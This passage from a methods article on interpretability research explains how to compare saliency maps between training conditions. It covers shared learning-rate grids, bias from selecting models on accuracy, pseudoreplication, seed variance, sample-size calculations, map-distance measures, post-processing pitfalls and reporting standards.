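| Average | 3.5% | 18.9% |

In the table, the stronger bias gives a larger share at every rate, which is more convincing than the same result at one rate. The effect is large at low rates and nearly absent at 0.8.

The average difference of 15.4 points is less useful on its own because it depends on the range of rates. It would be about 23 points for the three lowest rates and 8 points for the three highest. The averaged gene lists that Bensmail studied depended on the grid in the same way. A conventional grid recovered about 3 of the 11 genes specific to the most strongly penalized models, while a grid centred on those models recovered about 9.

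Averaged maps may match none of the models, as with the gene lists, and positive and negative scores for the same feature can cancel. It's safer to compute an outcome, such as the watermark's share of the map, for each model first and then average the differences between models with the same settings. The researcher should still report the results at each setting alongside the average.

Karimi and colleagues used this design to compare values of a hyperparameter across networks with randomly drawn settings. They also broke the results down by value, rounding each learning rate to the nearest of 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.05, and saw no clear pattern. But with only three values spread over a factor of 100, a change within a narrow range of learning rates would be easy to miss.

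The main objection to a shared range is that it may include settings nobody would use. Dropping the models that learned poorly could address this, but it causes other problems.

### What goes wrong when researchers select on accuracy

As with the accuracy groups in the study by Karimi and colleagues, keeping only accurate models can make hyperparameters depend on each other even if the researcher chose them independently. Suppose someone trains the two-feature model at ρ = 0.9 with every combination of two learning rates and two training lengths:

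| Learning rate | Steps | Squared error | Bias feature's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.03% | 4% |

On average, the bias feature's share is about 37% at the low rate and 17% at the high rate, a difference of 20 points. Keeping only models with an error below 2% excludes the low-rate model with short training. The remaining low-rate model trained for 50 steps, while the high-rate models trained for 30 on average. The difference between the rates then shrinks to 13 points, because the low-rate model's longer training partly makes up for its lower rate.

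Two variables that are independent in a whole population can be correlated in a group selected by something they both affect. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

Selecting models by their error can also remove part of the effect of the data. Of the ten models in the shared range of learning rates, six have an error below 0.5% on data like their training set: those with the four higher rates at ρ = 0.5, and those with rates of 0.4 and 0.8 at ρ = 0.9. If we keep only these six, the average share is 1.0% at ρ = 0.5 and 3.6% at ρ = 0.9, so the difference falls from 15.4 points to 2.6. This filter discards the strongly biased models in which the bias had the largest effect, and it leaves the two groups with different learning rates.

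Karimi and colleagues sorted their networks into eight groups by accuracy. To measure the effect of Adam among the most accurate networks, they could take comparison networks from the same accuracy group or use the same comparison networks for every group. With a common comparison group, the optimizer and accuracy change together, so their effects are hard to separate. Karimi and colleagues therefore made their comparisons within each accuracy group. They also avoided comparing the absolute size of an effect across groups.

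They acknowledge in their appendix that selecting on performance can make the hyperparameters depend on each other. They therefore measure how much the map differs between optimizers only among settings that lead to a certain level of accuracy. That comparison is useful to someone choosing between good models, but it doesn't show what would happen to the map if a developer changed only the optimizer, since that change might move the network into another accuracy group.

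Networks in the same group can still differ in accuracy. Each group contains a fixed share of the networks, so some groups span a wider range of accuracies than others. For house numbers, one group covers accuracies from 19.5% to 19.6%, while the top 1% of networks range from 65% to 78%.

Researchers can often show each model's accuracy alongside the measurement taken from its saliency map, rather than selecting models by accuracy. Ganesh and colleagues plot fairness against accuracy for each training run, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* plots the sensitivity of the maps against validation accuracy. Plotting a watermark's share of the map against accuracy would similarly show whether that share differs between conditions at the same accuracy, while keeping all the models in view.

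### Which design to use

To isolate the effect of the data, researchers should train models over the same range of learning rates in every condition and compare models trained at the same rate. If the budget allows only one rate, they should use the same settings in every condition and present the result as specific to that rate. They shouldn't drop models for low accuracy. Runs that failed numerically have no usable map, so researchers should report the number of these runs in each condition. To find out whether a difference is due only to slow learning, they can continue training or compare the models at equal training loss, and they should report this next to the original comparison.

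Separate tuning is better when the goal is to describe the models that practitioners would train. The validation data should resemble what practitioners have, so it should usually contain the same bias as the training data. Tuning on unbiased data may produce models that rely less on the bias feature than the ones in use. With separate tuning, researchers can't tell whether a difference between the maps comes from the data or from the chosen hyperparameters, so their conclusion should be about the whole process of tuning and training.

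When researchers test an explanation method, they instead want to know whether its maps agree with what each network relies on. The hyperparameters matter less if the researchers measure that reliance directly. All the methods should explain the same trained networks, so that no method gets an easier set. A minimum accuracy makes sense when the test assumes that the network has learned the task, as in GECOBench, but researchers should check that the networks above it still cover similar settings in each condition. The networks should also cover several learning rates, because a method may follow reliance well at one rate and poorly at another. If the test compares biased with unbiased networks, both groups need the same rates, so that the method doesn't get credit for detecting a difference in learning rate.

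Researchers who can tune hyperparameters in every condition don't have to choose one design in advance. If they search the same grid in each condition and save every model, they can compare models at equal settings, compare the best model from each condition, and look for pairs with equal performance. Large disagreements between these comparisons would show that the result depends on how the models were trained, which readers need to know before they attribute a changed map to the data.

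## How many models does a comparison need, and can the variation be reduced?

Detecting a moderate effect on saliency maps can take dozens of separately trained models per condition. Generating maps for more images takes much less compute than training more models, but it doesn't reduce seed noise.

### A thousand maps from one model

Suppose a researcher trains one model on weakly biased data and another on strongly biased data, then uses each to compute saliency maps for 1,000 test images. The bias feature's average share of the map is 0.20 for the first model and 0.30 for the second. (The numbers here and in the sample-size calculations below are invented.) If the share varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.20, treating the maps as independent observations gives the difference a standard error of about 0.009. The difference of 0.10 is then about 11 standard errors and looks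 conclusive.

But suppose the average share also varies between models that differ only in their seed, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference in average share between two such models then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a gap of 0.10 could easily arise even if the bias had no effect. All 1,000 maps from a model come from the same weights, so they share the seed's effect.

Counting maps from the same trained model as independent is called pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a similar mistake with a million data packets from one simulation, which amount to "one experimental unit, observed a million times". He recommends summarizing each independent run by one number and doing the statistics on those numbers. For saliency maps, each trained model is a run, and the number could be the average share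 of saliency that falls on the watermark across its maps.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two kinds of variation for a performance score, and the same arithmetic works for a map's share. With k models per condition, m images per model, a variance of σ² between models and a variance of v between images, the variance of a condition's average is

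σ²/k + v/(k·m)

In the example, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.00004. More images can shrink only the second.

The formula assumes that every model gets its own random sample of images. Researchers usually give all models the same images, which is sensible because differences between images then largely cancel. But the result describes those particular images. If the bias affects maps of kittens more than maps of adult cats, training more models on the same data won't correct for a test set with too many kittens.

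Ten models form 45 pairs, but the 45 distances between their maps aren't independent, because each model appears in nine of them. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) computes confidence intervals for its pairwise scores both by resampling models and by resampling pairs. The intervals from resampling models are two to three times wider.

One way to test whether the distance between two conditions is larger than chance would produce is to shuffle the condition labels among the models many times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. With three models per condition, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two groups leaves the distance unchanged, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. With four per condition, it can fall to about 0.03.

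Some papers repeat training for their performance figures but not for their maps. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), on detecting leukaemia, reports the performance of its deep networks over three seeds but shows Grad-CAM maps from only one.

### Crossing condition, learning rate and seed

In a crossed design, the researcher trains models at every combination of condition and learning rate, with several seeds for each. Suppose the average shares on the bias feature are:

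| | Low learning rate | High learning rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bias | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Strong bias | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Each condition's average differs from the overall average of 0.14 by 0.06, so the condition contributes a variance of 0.06² = 0.0036. The learning rate contributes the same amount. If these two effects only added, the share for a strong bias at the low rate would be 0.14 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.26. The actual share is 0.30, and the other three cells also differ from their sums by 0.04. These differences are the interaction, which contributes a variance of 0.04² = 0.0016. If models in the same cell have a standard deviation of 0.05, seed noise adds 0.05² = 0.0025. The condition and the learning rate then each account for 32% of the total variance, the interaction for 14% and seed noise for 22%.

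The interaction means the bias matters more at the low learning rate, which the averages alone wouldn't show. With one seed per cell, the interaction would be indistinguishable from seed noise. The percentages also depend on the learning rates chosen, since rates further apart would probably give the learning rate a larger share.

*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) points out that earlier analyses of this kind ignored interactions between training settings and properties of the data. These interactions matter most in a study of dataset bias. *DECoVaC* (2019) uses a mixed model with the optimizer, the other hyperparameters, the seed and the rerun as factors. A rerun repeats training with the same seed, which can still produce a different model on some hardware. The mixed model that Clark and colleagues fitted to their watermark data could also be used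 here, with trained networks instead of pictures as the sample.

Using the same seeds in every cell can make the comparison more precise. Models with the same starting weights may have similar peculiarities, which cancel when the researcher subtracts one model's result from the other's. But as *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) notes, reusing seeds across conditions doesn't make the conditions independent replicates. Five seeds in two conditions at four learning rates give 40 models but only five independent sets of starting weights. A cautious researcher would average the difference between conditions over the learning rates for each seed, then analyze the resulting five numbers.

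Changing the "seed" can mean changing the starting weights, the data order or the dropout pattern. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied each of these separately, training 100 models for each. On tabular data, the starting weights generally changed the maps the most, and agreement between maps was also low when all three varied. The differences between the three sources were smaller on images, but the image models also had a different architecture.

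The training data can also change saliency maps. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a study of heat stress in corals, tests combinations of seeds and data splits. When only the seed changed, the features selected by gradient saliency overlapped no more than random selections. They overlapped somewhat more when only the training samples changed, so the starting weights mattered more than the data. This is an extreme case, though, because thirteen samples give a network little to learn from.

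### How many models are enough?

To detect a difference δ between two conditions with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ²/δ²

models per condition, where σ is the standard deviation between models. Power is the probability of a significant result if the difference is real. For δ = 0.05, the invented example gives:

| Standard deviation between models | Models per condition |
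|---|---|
| 0.10 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 16 |

Halving the standard deviation cuts the number of models to a quarter. If both conditions use the same seeds and the paired models' shares have a correlation of 0.5, the number needed per condition falls from 63 to about 32. With two learning rates, 32 models per cell are enough to detect the bias's average effect. Detecting a 0.05 difference in the bias effect between the two rates (an interaction) would take about 126 models per cell, or 504 in total.

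Krishnamachari recommends at least ten seeds and considers 30 comfortable. With a standard deviation of 0.10, a comparison using ten models per condition would reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 or more. The number of models needed therefore depends on the size of the effect of interest and has to be calculated for each comparison.

Researchers usually have to estimate σ from a few pilot models, which gives a poor estimate. If five pilot models have a standard deviation of 0.05, the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.14, in which case the comparison would need about 130 models instead of 16. Knopov and Shvai found that using an upper confidence bound on the pilot variance substantially reduces the risk of training too few models.

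Showing that a learning rate makes no relevant difference takes about as many models as detecting a difference. A non-significant result from three models per condition isn't enough, because so few models would also miss most real effects. The researcher has to choose a margin in advance and show that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. With a margin of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, this takes about 69 models per condition for 80% power, even if the true difference is zero. In the example that motivated Knopov and Shvai, two training methods differed by less than 0.006 in AUROC. With two runs each, the chance of showing that they were equivalent within 0.01 was about 3%, and 80% power would have taken 12 runs each.

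These numbers are realistic for small models. Wilming and colleagues completed 464 training runs in about nine hours. They are unrealistic for a network that takes a week to train, so a comparison of two such networks is better presented as a case study.

### Choosing a distance between maps

A map's share inside a known region gives one number per map. Other measures compare two maps directly. Rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels, while top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring pixels that the two maps have in common. The measures can disagree even for maps with five pixels. Here each map is compared with A = (5, 4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the known region is the first two pixels:

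| Map | Rank correlation with A | Same top pixel? | Overlap of top two | Share in region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = (5, 4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.6 | Yes | 100% | 94% |
| C = (4, 5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.9 | No | 100% | 94% |
| D = (9, 0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | Yes | 50% | 94% |

Map B looks the same as A to a user, but its rank correlation with A is only 0.6 because two unimportant pixels have swapped ranks. In a photograph with thousands of background pixels, rank correlation may mostly measure the background. The share of saliency in the region stays at 94% for every map, even D, which highlights only half of it.

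The structural similarity index slides a small window over both maps and compares their average, contrast and pattern in each position:

SSIM = (2μₐμᵦ + c₁)(2σₐᵦ + c₂) / [(μₐ² + μᵦ² + c₁)(σₐ² + σᵦ² + c₂)]

Here μ and σ² are a map's mean and variance within the window, σₐᵦ is the covariance of the two maps, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. In a window where both maps are blank, the index is exactly 1. Two mostly blank maps can therefore get a high score even if they highlight different things.

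The apparent stability of saliency maps across seeds depends on the measure. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) computes gradient attributions for several route-planning networks, each trained with four seeds. The most important stop matched in only about half of the seed pairs. The most important family of features matched in 95 to 99% of the pairs for one kind of network, but in only about 63% for others.

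Each measure also needs a baseline. Two random selections of 10% of an image's pixels overlap by 10% on average, whatever the image's size. A uniform map gives a region a share of the total saliency equal to its share of the image's area, so a watermark of 1,983 pixels, the size used in the cat-and-dog experiment, gets a larger share in a small image than in a large one. Dividing by the region's share of the area corrects for this.

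If the study is about a known bias feature, the best primary measure is the share of saliency inside the feature's region, because it shows whether saliency on that feature rose or fell. Without a known region, top-k overlap at several values of k is easier to interpret than structural similarity.

### How processing hides or creates differences

Most software processes a map before displaying it. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) uses a typical procedure, which adds up the absolute values of the three colour channels, caps the sums at the 99th percentile and rescales the result to the range from 0 to 1. All three steps can affect a comparison.

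Taking absolute values removes the sign of each score. If a watermark scores +3 in one model and −3 in another, it is evidence for "dog" in the first and against it in the second, but the processed maps are identical. Absolute values can also make noise look like importance. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of the image and each of its pixels scores 2 in two models. The background scores are noise around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first model and 1 in the second. After taking absolute values, the average background pixel scores 0.4 in the first and 0.8 in the second, so the watermark's share of the total score is 21% in the first and 12% in the second, even though its own scores are the same.

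Clipping a saliency map at its 99th percentile can remove the effect under study. Suppose a watermark covers 0.5% of the pixels and scores 10 in one model and 100 in another, while every other pixel scores 1. The 99th percentile is 1 in both maps, so clipping leaves every pixel at 1 and the maps become identical.

Dividing by the maximum makes every pixel depend on the largest one. The maps (5, 5, 5, 5) and (10, 5, 5, 5) differ only in the first pixel, but after normalization they are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which differ only in the other three. Normalization also removes differences in overall magnitude, which matter when comparing how sensitive models are.

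Researchers should save the raw, signed maps and choose how to process them before comparing conditions. If the result changes when they leave out a step such as clipping, they should report both results.

### Can training make maps vary less?

Some training methods produce cleaner maps, but there is less evidence that they make separately trained models agree. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* compares standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a block that blurs the feature maps inside the network. It keeps all other training settings the same.

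As noted earlier, adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier under noise (here measured by structural similarity), but less stable in another respect. That respect is relative output stability, which divides the relative change in a map by the change in the logits for small alterations that leave the predicted class the same. Higher values mean less stable maps. These are the results for gradient maps:

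| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability, Fashion MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Instability, ImageNette (photographs) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Smoothing recovered part of the lost stability, but almost none on CIFAR-10. With Integrated Gradients, adversarial training also reduced stability on all three datasets, but smoothing recovered at least half of the lost stability on CIFAR-10.

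Some of the worsening could come from the measure. Adversarial training teaches a network to change its output less when the image changes slightly. If the map changes by 20% in both a normally trained and an adversarially trained network, but the logits change by 0.1 in the first and 0.05 in the second, the ratio of map change to logit change doubles from 2 to 4. Concentrated maps also have more pixels near zero, where a tiny absolute change is a large relative one. Structural similarity is high for nearly blank areas, so the improvement under noise could also be partly an artefact.

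The measurements are averages over 1,000 test images, with no mention of repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be no larger than the variation between seeds. They also measure only how the maps respond to changes in the image. A network's maps can change little when the image changes slightly but still differ greatly from those of the same network trained with another seed.

The strength of adversarial training also matters. In the 2020 skin lesion study, *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, the maps changed considerably with ε, the maximum size of the alterations used in training. For one picture, the map mainly highlighted hairs at ε = 1 and moved to the lesion as ε increased. At 8 and above, the maps became very noisy. A value of 4 seemed best for three of four pictures but gave a noisy map for the fourth. The study's hypothesis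 is that each image has its own best value.

Seed noise could explain this pattern, because the same study found that maps differ visibly between seeds. Choosing ε separately for each image would also mean explaining each prediction with a different network, selected because its map looks clear.

In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) hide the features with the smallest gradients during training and add a term to the loss that penalizes the network if its output changes. This made the saliency maps less noisy without reducing accuracy, but an epoch on CIFAR-10 took about 75 seconds instead of 24. They ran every experiment five times, but their main results concern the quality of the maps, not how well the five runs agree.

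Even if one of these methods reduced variation between seeds, using it in a bias study would change what the study measures. It would measure how the bias affects adversarially trained networks, which may use the bias feature differently from ordinary ones. Lower learning rates can also make explanations agree more, possibly because the networks have learned less.

### Averaging over models

Averaging maps over M independently trained models divides the variance due to the seed by M. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies averaging for SHAP rankings of correlated features, mainly with boosted trees. It claims that when 25 or more models are averaged, two features swap places less than 1% of the time.

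Their own formula shows that this can't hold for every pair of features. If Δ is the true gap in average importance between two features and σ is the standard deviation of that gap between models, the number of models needed is

M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

The factor 2.71 is 1.645², which corresponds to a 5% chance of getting the order wrong if the gaps are normally distributed. For a 1% chance, the factor is 5.41, so 25 models are enough only if Δ is at least 0.47σ. If Δ is 0.1σ, averaging over 25 models still gives the wrong order about 31% of the time. If the features are equally important, adding models can't settle their order, and Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a tie.

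Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP are linear in the model's score, so the average of several models' maps for a class is exactly the map of an ensemble that averages their scores. The average map is therefore a correct explanation of that ensemble, but it may be wrong for any one of the models, as with Bensmail's gene lists. Watson and colleagues also found that ensembles don't always make explanations much more consistent.

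Apicella and colleagues advise publishing an averaged map with its spread, such as the standard deviation of each score or how often each feature appears in the top k. A doctor could then see whether a region's scores are similar across the models or near zero in half of them.

Averaging over models doesn't reduce the number of models needed to compare conditions. If an average of ten models has a tenth of the variance of a single model, the researcher needs a tenth as many averages, but each average uses ten models, so the total is about the same.

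### Why a stable map need not be faithful

An edge-detection filter does not use the network, so its maps are identical across seeds but contain no information about what the model has learned.

Stability can conflict with faithfulness even for a method that works well. The linear models with weights (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) give their two features opposite orders of importance. A single ranking for both models must be wrong for at least one of them, unless it ties the features. This conflict is the core of Caraker and colleagues' argument that no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete.

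Users' opinions don't settle the matter either. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 students rated maps from the three kinds of network for trust from 1 to 5. The averages were 2.02 for standard training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing, although the standard networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on the datasets shown. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁴⁰, are smaller than the test can produce with 65 independent participants, so the analysis probably treated every rating as independent, which would be another case of pseudoreplication.

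Tests that remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure the loss of accuracy are more relevant. Adversarial training made Integrated Gradients more faithful by such a test on CIFAR-10 (0.49 against 0.42), but smoothing made it less faithful on Fashion MNIST (0.28 against 0.32 for standard training). However, the replacement pixels can affect the prediction, as they can when covering a watermark. Ismail and colleagues found that the result on handwritten digits depended strongly on what replaced the pixels, and argue that such tests may be unreliable unless the researcher knows what an uninformative pixel looks like. A researcher who has planted a feature can instead compare the map with the model's reliance on that feature.

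### What to report

*Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022) asks researchers to publish all details of their hyperparameter search and to train each model from several initializations. A paper that compares saliency maps between training conditions should report:

- the range of every hyperparameter searched, and the number of runs per condition
- the rule for selecting models, including which validation data it used and whether those data contained the bias
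- the chosen hyperparameters for each condition, even if they are the same
- the number of seeds, what each seed controls, whether conditions share seeds, and how many runs failed
- each model's performance on data with and without the bias, and its final training loss
- each model's reliance on the bias feature, measured without a saliency method
- the saliency method's settings, the score it explains (logit or probability), and every processing step from the raw map to the reported number
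- the spread between models alongside each average, with confidence intervals that treat the trained model as the unit
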